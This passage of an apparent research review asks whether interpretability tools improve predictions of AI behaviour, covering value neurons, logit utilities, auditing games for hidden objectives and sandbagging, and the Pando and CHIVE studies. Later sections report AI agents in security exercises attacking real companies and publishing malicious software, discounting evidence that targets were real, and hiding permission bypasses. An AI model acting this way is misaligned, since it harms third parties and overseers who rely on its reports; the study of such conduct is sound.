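A model that has learned from reward might also represent how much reward to expect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for related signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned from examples in its prompt. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models solving problems step by step, mostly in mathematics. In their setup, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will go on to reach the correct answer.

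Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict this value from a model's activations, then discarded the inputs it weighted least. The network kept most of its accuracy with fewer than 1% of the inputs. They call these remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is one number in a layer's activations.

Their dopamine neurons are named after brain cells whose activity reflects the difference between expected and actual reward. In reinforcement learning, this difference is the temporal-difference error,

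$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the solution after paragraph $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is almost 1 here. The researchers estimated $V$ by having the model finish the solution several times from each point. If 40% of the attempts succeed before a paragraph and 90% succeed after it, the error is about +0.5, because the paragraph made success much more likely than expected. A mistake gives a negative error.

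These readings are fairly weak. In 67% of comparisons, averaged over four models and two sets of problems, the value neurons' score before a model began its answer was higher for a problem it would solve than for one it would fail. Ranking problems by question length was right 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. The value neurons could therefore partly reflect the question's difficulty, which is visible in the text. The dopamine neurons' rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.28 across layers, even when only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3 were counted.

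The ablation results are more striking. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They repeated this for each of four early layers, and average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. The damage was much smaller on questions that only required recalling facts, as these results for the earliest of the four layers show:

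| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The model evidently needs these neurons to reason well, but the experiment doesn't show that this is because they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the selected neurons may just have unusually large activations. Any damage may also compound more over a long solution than over a short factual answer. A useful control would be a long task with little to evaluate, such as copying out a passage.

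There is also a gap between expecting success and choosing an action. For an idealised agent that follows the exponential rule, Xu and colleagues write the policy as

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. $V(s)$ is the same for every action in that situation, so it can't favour one over another. An agent could predict accurately that it will fail a problem without the prediction playing any part in its next step.

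The dopamine neurons are closer to what a choice requires, because they indicate whether a particular step helped. When the researchers generated four candidates for each next step and kept the one their dopamine probe scored highest, average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method. This shows that the probe's scores are useful for selecting steps. But the researchers' program made the selections, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the same information to choose its own steps.

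Predicting reward also doesn't imply desiring it. Two reward-trained models share about 44% of their top value neurons with the base model they were trained from, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so the signal seems to exist largely before reinforcement learning.

These results don't yet confirm, refine or overturn a utility model of the agent's choices. They would begin to if editing the value reading partway through a solution changed what the agent did next. If the agent decides whether to start over based on how likely it is to succeed, lowering the reading after a correct step should make it abandon a sound approach, and raising the reading after a mistake should make it carry on. Neither edit should make the agent's arithmetic worse.

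### Utilities in the output scores

Researchers can also look for preferences at the end of the computation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks a token by the exponential rule, with logits as the utilities and a setting called the temperature in place of $1/\beta$. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same rule to infer people's utilities from noisy choices. Economists have to estimate the utilities, but anyone who can run an open-weight model can read its logits directly.

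The correspondence between logits and utilities is exact, but it holds for every token a model produces, including when it names the capital of France. Editing a logit also changes the choice by construction. Calling the logits utilities requires evidence that they vary with the options as an agent's preferences would.

Buchanan and Foster tested this by having twelve models choose between two investments, A and B, with a single token. For each investment they assumed the utility

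$$U = m - \lambda(m^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $m$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\lambda$ measures aversion to risk. They then worked out which $\lambda$ best explained the differences between the two logits. For the five commercial models, they mostly had to estimate it from repeated choices instead.

Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. For example, suppose a risky investment has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while a safer one has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. For Qwen 3 8B, $\lambda$ is 0.0031, which gives the risky option a utility of 6.9 and the safer one 5.6. For Ministral 3 8B, $\lambda$ is 0.0114, and the utilities are −1.4 and 4.4. Given the fitted scale of each model's logits, Qwen should choose the risky option about 60% of the time and Ministral about 36%. The formula explained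 between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit differences among the seven open-weight models.

The models also ranked the investments consistently. They always preferred an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third investment that was worse than the original two changed the relative odds of choosing each of those two, severely in some models.

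Qwen 3 14B also favored one position, giving it almost all the probability when the two investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but position could easily decide between different investments if it has the same effect on every comparison, as their regression assumes. The logits differed by roughly 7.6 when the investments were identical, and each extra percentage point of return adds only about 0.63 in the fitted model, so position would be worth about 12 percentage points of return. They correct for it by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, so the fitted utilities describe the average of two presentations and may badly mispredict the choice in either one.

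The study identifies how the output scores depend on risk and return and how those scores become a choice, but not how the earlier layers compare the options. In principle, an observer could get the same estimates by asking the model the same question many times, as Buchanan and Foster did with commercial models. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Developers can therefore change this preference, but the result doesn't show where the network computes it.

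Requiring an answer in one token makes the choice easy to measure but unlike most decisions an agent makes. Buchanan and Foster compare this kind of choice to fast, intuitive thinking in people. One of the Llama models put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, which suggests that it would often have started its answer with something else. A model that reasons before it answers may also choose differently, since its preference can change along the way, as the grid agent's did.

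These results confirm the behavioural utility model's account of how the models rank investments. They refine its account of how strongly the models prefer one investment to another by showing that this strength depends on the order of the options and on which other options are offered.

### A test over many steps

An agent that works for many steps has to keep pursuing an outcome, make sacrifices for it, and change its plan when something goes wrong. A vector that determines a single choice might not affect any of this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, higher-ranked outcomes did not produce sustained effort, and steering toward one of two tasks might not either.

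A decisive experiment could use an agent that has time to complete only one of two jobs, such as repairing a database or writing a report. Researchers would fit its utilities from ordinary episodes in which the number of steps each job takes varies. For example, the agent might normally repair the database unless that takes at least five more steps than writing the report. Researchers would then raise the preference reading for the report only while the agent processes the description of the two jobs, and measure how many extra steps it will now accept to write the report.

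If the reading is a value that drives the agent's choices, an edit that makes the agent accept three extra steps for the report in one set of episodes should make it accept about three in new ones. The agent should also find another way to write the report when its first attempt fails, and return to the database if it learns that someone else has already written it. An edit that only favours the report's first command would not produce this pattern, nor would one that makes the report more salient, if the agent stops pursuing it after a few steps.

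Researchers would also need to check that the edit hasn't changed the agent's beliefs. If the agent now expects the report to take fewer steps, it may choose the report for that reason, much as the edits to the maze agent's cheese channels seemed to change where it located the cheese. Before and after the edit, researchers should measure how many steps the agent expects each job to take and how likely it thinks it is to succeed. They could also ask the agent which job would be better for the company. If the edit changes its answer but not the job it does, the reading represents what is good without driving the choice.

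The last part of the experiment would remove the reading, along with any other directions that carry the same information. If the agent depends on this information to choose between the jobs, its choices should stop following the fitted utilities, but it should still be able to do either job when told to. Random edits used for comparison would have to reduce its skill at the jobs as much as the removal does, because edits of equal size can do very different amounts of damage.

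## Whether internal readings improve predictions of behaviour

An internal reading can be accurate, and even identify something that drives the agent's choices, without improving predictions of those choices. For example, a probe may show that the delivery robot represents the parcel as north of it. If the robot has gone straight to the parcel in every earlier test, an observer would already expect it to turn north. To find out what internal tools add, researchers need to compare predictions made with them to predictions based only on the agent's behaviour and its transcript, the written record of its instructions and responses.

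### Finding a hidden objective

An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 was an apparent success for internal tools. They gave a language model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these beliefs, listed in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to satisfy these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to conceal them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

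Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. But this was only one of several techniques used in the game. Another, purely behavioural technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out information that it withholds when it answers as the assistant.

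The game can't show how much the autoencoders added. Measuring that would require the same team to search with and without them, but a team that knows the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a similar game with models that deliberately underperform, warns that a single team's result doesn't give a detection rate, and that a method's success after the answer is known is weak evidence that it would have worked beforehand.

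Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can restart an investigation from scratch any number of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could chat with a model, use one extra tool, and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This was a behavioural tool, in which a second language model wrote many varied openings and the model under investigation continued them.

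Internal tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

Sometimes the investigating agent had a good clue and failed to use it. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that returned the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. These success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent using it, and a better agent might get more from the same readings.

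### When a model won't explain itself

A tool may also seem to reveal hidden information that a direct question would have produced. In *Pando* (April 2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues addressed this by controlling how much their models revealed about themselves. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's colour, brand and horsepower. Each model learned a randomly generated decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. One group also learned to explain its answers faithfully, another learned to give false explanations that cited only irrelevant fields, and a third group had no training in explanation.

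To test each method, the researchers gave a language model ten of the trained model's decisions and the method's output on the same ten inputs. This language model inferred a rule, and a second one applied the rule to 90 new inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If the best possible predictor has accuracy $A_0$ without the tool's output and $A_W$ with it, then

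$$A_0 \le A_W \le A_0 + \sqrt{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)/2},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If the tool only repeats what the explanation has already given away, $I$ is zero and an ideal predictor gains nothing.

The percentages of new decisions predicted correctly, each with a margin of error of about two points, were as follows:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
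|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models why they had made their decisions gave the best predictions when their explanations were faithful, but slightly worse predictions than the ten decisions alone when their explanations were misleading.

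The internal methods that helped were both based on gradients. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $e_i$ be the numbers that represent token $i$ at the network's input. The importance of field $j$ is then

$$g_j = \sum_{i \in j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert,$$

which measures how much the decision would shift if the tokens in that field changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related way of scoring how much each field contributes to the decision.

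The other methods mostly showed what the model had read, not what it used to decide. One of them, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of the network into scores for tokens. In one scenario, the identity of the field being scored explained 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores, and whether the field was in the model's rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the field's identity explained only 3%, and membership in the rule explained a further 56%.

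The last row of the table makes the gain from gradients less impressive. It shows the results of a program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. Without access to the network, the program nearly matches relevance patching when explanations are misleading, and comes within about three points of it otherwise. Its built-in assumption that the rule is a decision tree gives it an unfair advantage, but its success shows that the ten decisions contained information that the language model did not extract. The inequality applies only to an ideal predictor, so a real one can also benefit from a tool that presents the same information more conveniently.

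Internal access helped most when there were few decisions to learn from. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points in the groups with no explanation or a misleading one. Internal access helped less with complicated rules. When a rule used four fields, every method's accuracy was between about 57% and 61%. Relevance patching still identified the fields much better than the decisions alone did, with an F1 score of 57 against 34. But the predictor also needed the rule's thresholds, such as the horsepower above which the answer changes.

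### Predicting the effect of an edit

Pando's models follow rules that researchers planted in them, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, edits prompts much as Singh and colleagues did to test models' motives, but for thousands of behaviours.

The pipeline first collects 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model picks out unexpected behaviours and writes a yes/no question that defines each one. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, in which it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

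In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to assume that the function returned numbers between a minimum and a maximum.

Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to write claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using the transcript and, in some cases, up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

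The scores below cover 1,294 claims. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
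| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when they varied how many calls the predictor could make. They also had another Claude model optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success.

### What the readings left out

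The predictors did use the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one example where the tool helped, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma did not change its recommendation when the prompt included the requirement.

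In another example, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a famous name, and lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

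Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail to help because they rarely indicate what causes the behaviour. The readings nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the transcript usually showed both already. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims the researchers checked. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions based on transcripts improved the score by only 0.001.

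Together with the results from Pando, this suggests that whether a tool improves predictions depends partly on what it measures. Gradients estimate how the output would respond to a change in the input, which is close to the information needed to predict behaviour. The CHIVE comparison didn't include gradients, so it would be worth testing whether they help on natural behaviours, where the cause may be the meaning of a whole sentence instead of the value of a labelled field.

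Language models can sometimes suggest the same explanations as internal tools when given only a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts. Internal tools may still suggest explanations that nobody had considered, since four cases are too few to rule that out, but the results suggest that telling good hypotheses from bad ones is harder than coming up with them.

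A model might also use its own internal states to predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how prompt edits would change its responses, and trained a Llama model of similar size on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Training improved the models' predictions, but apparently by teaching them how the target tends to behave. An earlier study of the same two models found that each had an advantage in predicting itself on a narrower task, so it remains an open question whether models can use their internal states in this way.

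### Why harder cases may differ

Most behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. In their blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that tools can detect more easily. They also point out that developers often use these tools to make claims about what a model believed, for example in the system cards published with new models, and CHIVE doesn't test such claims directly.

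The test's design also favours the transcript. CHIVE looks for causes by editing prompts, so the causes it finds are in text that every predictor can read. If a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested but never writes this down, the transcript may contain little evidence of the cause.

Claims about belief often imply a prediction. If researchers report that an agent thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, readers will probably infer that it wouldn't have bypassed the restriction otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools' readings are only suggestive until the tools do better on cases with known answers. They recommend checking such claims by editing the prompt or the activations, though they admit it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause.

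### How the test models were trained

The kinds of tools that failed on CHIVE's natural behaviours had clearly helped investigators in earlier games with planted behaviours. Training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces of their subject throughout the model's activations. If a model has learned to hint at a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though the conversation doesn't mention it, but there is no such anomaly to find when a model copies a default setting.

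In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the success of tools that examine a model's internals depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. If the tools detected a quirk more easily in some models than in others, it was therefore unlikely to be because those models showed it more strongly.

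Detection rates still varied widely. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in fresh models of a different type trained on those models' responses. The rate was also low, at 10.8%, when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Using the original training data is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice.

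The order of the methods from easiest to hardest to detect also changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. Even generating the training data differently could change how easy the same quirk was to find. These were very small models with harmless quirks, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But a success on one planted behaviour, including the hidden objective in the 2025 game, is weak evidence about behaviour that arose in some other way. The same caution applies to Pando, whose models all learned their rules through one kind of narrow training.

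### Failures that develop over many steps

These comparisons mostly concern single responses or short conversations, but an agent can make a poor decision early in an episode and carry it out competently for many steps. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish surface errors, such as a badly formed command, from trajectory errors, where each command is valid but the agent has chosen the wrong thing to do. They argue that present tools are poorly suited to explaining trajectory errors.

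Researchers usually find a cause by comparing two runs that differ in a single respect. This is hard to do when an agent is browsing the web, because one different click leads to a different page, after which the runs differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The outcome also depends on the website, which is outside the neural network that interpretability tools examine.

One agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website and tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. In 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions involved something not on the list of available actions. Researchers tried to produce this error by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent invented an action only 38% of the time and otherwise picked another valid one. Adjusting the most promising components of the network corrected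 at most 8.9% of the errors.

A probe did much better, scoring 0.80 on the scale used for CHIVE. Before the agent had written anything, the probe could distinguish the steps where the agent would invent an action from those where it wouldn't. Steering along the probe's direction prevented up to 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But both the probe and the steering became substantially less effective when the researchers presented the same list of actions in a different format.

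The task and the list may be enough to predict the error, so the probe's success alone doesn't show that internal access improves the prediction. For example, an agent that needs to search is presumably more likely to invent a search box when the page doesn't have one. The right comparison would be a predictor given only the task and the list. The probe's readings also come from the same step as the error, so they show that the agent is already inclined towards a mistake before it writes its action, but not that the mistake began several steps earlier. To show that, researchers would need readings from earlier steps that predict later errors better than the transcript up to the same point does.

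### What would change each side's mind

The Pando and CHIVE results are evidence against the view that today's readings improve predictions by themselves. They are weaker evidence against the mechanistic view as a whole, because neither study allowed edits to activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded edits because an edit can come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is meant to forecast. In Sokoban, however, the best evidence came from edits and from the network's weights, and it led to the correct prediction that the agent would take a longer route that had a head start.

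Researchers could let predictors edit activations and still compare them fairly by limiting where they may make the edits. Two teams would get the same number of runs of the agent in one set of situations. One team could edit only the prompts, while the other could also edit activations. Both would then predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. Since neither team could run the agent in those situations, any advantage for the second team would come from what it had learned about the agent.

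The situations should include some where behavioural evidence is scarce. A full CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars, so nobody needs an internal tool to explain a behaviour they can easily reproduce. Internal tools would be more useful for an incident that depended on a website which has since changed, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Aghzal and colleagues add that testing may miss a rare failure, whereas someone who knew its mechanism could monitor for it. Researchers can't check predictions in such cases, but they could approximate these cases with episodes they can rerun, withholding the results from the predictors and choosing episodes whose transcripts offer few clues.

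A behaviourist should accept that internal access adds something if it repeatedly improved predictions of behaviours that nobody had planted, in episodes where the transcript was uninformative, and if equally capable predictors with more behavioural data couldn't catch up. The gains in Pando don't meet that standard. Another failure to explain simple coding mistakes shouldn't matter much to mechanists, but they should become more doubtful if gradients, activation edits and circuit-level methods also failed in those episodes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

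## How accounts of real agent incidents were revised

After a real incident, investigators usually have a record of what the agent did. But they can't check an account of its motives against a known answer, as they could if someone had planted the rule it followed, and they may not be able to recreate the situation exactly. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to explain why their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Within six weeks, Anthropic had substantially changed its explanation.

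### Motives a model doesn't state

Anthropic was already studying the internals of models that misbehaved. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, it called the model its best-aligned so far by nearly every available measure, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning. Anthropic also analyzed the model's activations when it acted too aggressively, hid a way around its permissions, or hid that it had access to the correct answer.

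In such cases, a model may give a harmless reason for an action while its activations suggest concealment. The card also covers features associated with transgressive actions. These are easy to misread, because a feature that is active when an agent breaks a rule might make the agent more likely to break it, or might represent that the act is forbidden. Strengthening the feature should increase rule-breaking if it contributes to the behavior, and probably reduce it if it represents the prohibition.

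Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Anthropic measured this unstated awareness in Mythos Preview and tried inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. As in Sokoban, the effects of such an edit need to be compared with those of random edits.

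In the incidents that followed, some models made the opposite mistake. They treated real systems as part of a test.

### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that began as capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company it had mistaken for the fictional target.

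Anthropic concluded that the models had been doing their assigned task, mostly while falsely believing that everything they could reach was simulated. It considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The evidence came largely from the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better.

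This account implies that the model had acceptable preferences but a false belief. If this is right, stronger evidence that its target is real should make a model less likely to attack. Anthropic tested this prediction in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed.

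### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each command the model had run, without the rest of the record. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly described new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated in 72% and hadn't addressed whether it was real in 27%.

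The gap suggests bias but probably overstates it. The separate instances had to say whether each output looked real, while the original model could ignore the question. The separate instances also hadn't read the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. And Anthropic doesn't report how often the separate instances would judge outputs from a simulated network to be real. That rate could be high, because security exercises often include realistic details.

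The prompt alone could not justify ignoring strong evidence indefinitely. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet. After seven independent outputs, the odds are

$$99 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.77,$$

which slightly favours the real internet. But if the agent thinks the simulation is elaborate enough to produce the same outputs, they are equally likely either way and the odds never change. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this. When it found many real internet domains, it took them as signs of a very elaborate simulation. It never systematically tested that idea.

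Better evidence of bias came from pausing the record at many points and asking Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published, around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

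The model's answers also depended on how much of its earlier work was available to it. The system twice compressed the older part of the record to save space. Acknowledgements fell to almost zero after the first compression but rose to about 40% after the second. Compression added no evidence about the outside world, so changes in how the earlier work was presented may have altered what the model would state.

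Anthropic found weaker signs that the model was suppressing doubts. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

### Changing the evidence

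To test what drove Mythos 5's actions, Anthropic resampled them from two points in the record. At action 58, the model was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the package. Before resampling, Anthropic added technical details that made the internet look more real or more simulated.

At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of continuations without evidence of a real internet and 88% with it. It acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of continuations in both cases. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of continuations in every version. This result is strong evidence against the July account, which implied that a model would act more carefully if it had better evidence.

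However, the added details may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. After the continuations, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 17% of continuations with evidence of a real internet, 10% with no added evidence, and 3% with evidence of a simulation. The error bars for the first two figures overlapped. These figures combine both points in the record, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88%. But if the model's belief barely changed, we shouldn't expect its actions to change much either.

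Researchers saw a much larger effect when they added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This is hard to reconcile with the model being completely indifferent to whether its targets were real.

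A simple decision rule shows why the model's true belief matters. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the target being real, $B$ the value it places on making progress if the target is simulated, and $H$ the weight it gives to the harm if the target is real. It proceeds if

$$(1-p)B > pH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to at most 2% when asked why it was continuing. If it really believed the 5% figure, it could have weighted the harm almost 19 times as heavily as the progress and still continued. With a true estimate of 50%, it would have continued only if it gave the harm less weight than the progress. Because the same action is consistent with very different preferences, the joint view tries to estimate beliefs separately.

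This rule also leaves out the model's tendency to continue whatever it has been doing. When a reminder that only the named systems were in scope was the last thing in the record, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations. When the same reminder came three turns earlier, with further work after it, the model stopped in only 40%. Anthropic also observed this pattern in the other two incidents.

### Two models that decided differently

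The internal research model put more effort into working out whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens before wrongly concluding that it was in a complete replica. A separate instance judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This is a fairer comparison than the one for Mythos 5, because the original model was trying to answer the same question. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

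The model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic resampled from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, about half of the runs would stop within 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated, in which case the model might continue indefinitely.

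Evidence about the target did affect whether the model backed off. It never backed off when researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off only to 14%.

Having no way to end the task seems to have contributed to the attack. In another test, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run of that test, the model gave up within four turns of losing its original target. In a fourth incident, found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and also attacked a third party's systems.

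Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When asked, it said that its target was a real company 89% of the time, and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and its name matched. Anthropic changed the record and measured how often the model continued to interact with the company's system:

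| Change to the record | Continued to interact |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A direct note from the user that access is prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 therefore responded to evidence about authorisation, but not to further evidence that the company was real. With the notice, most of the remaining interactions were read-only. These results refine the July account, which already noted that this model knew its target was real.

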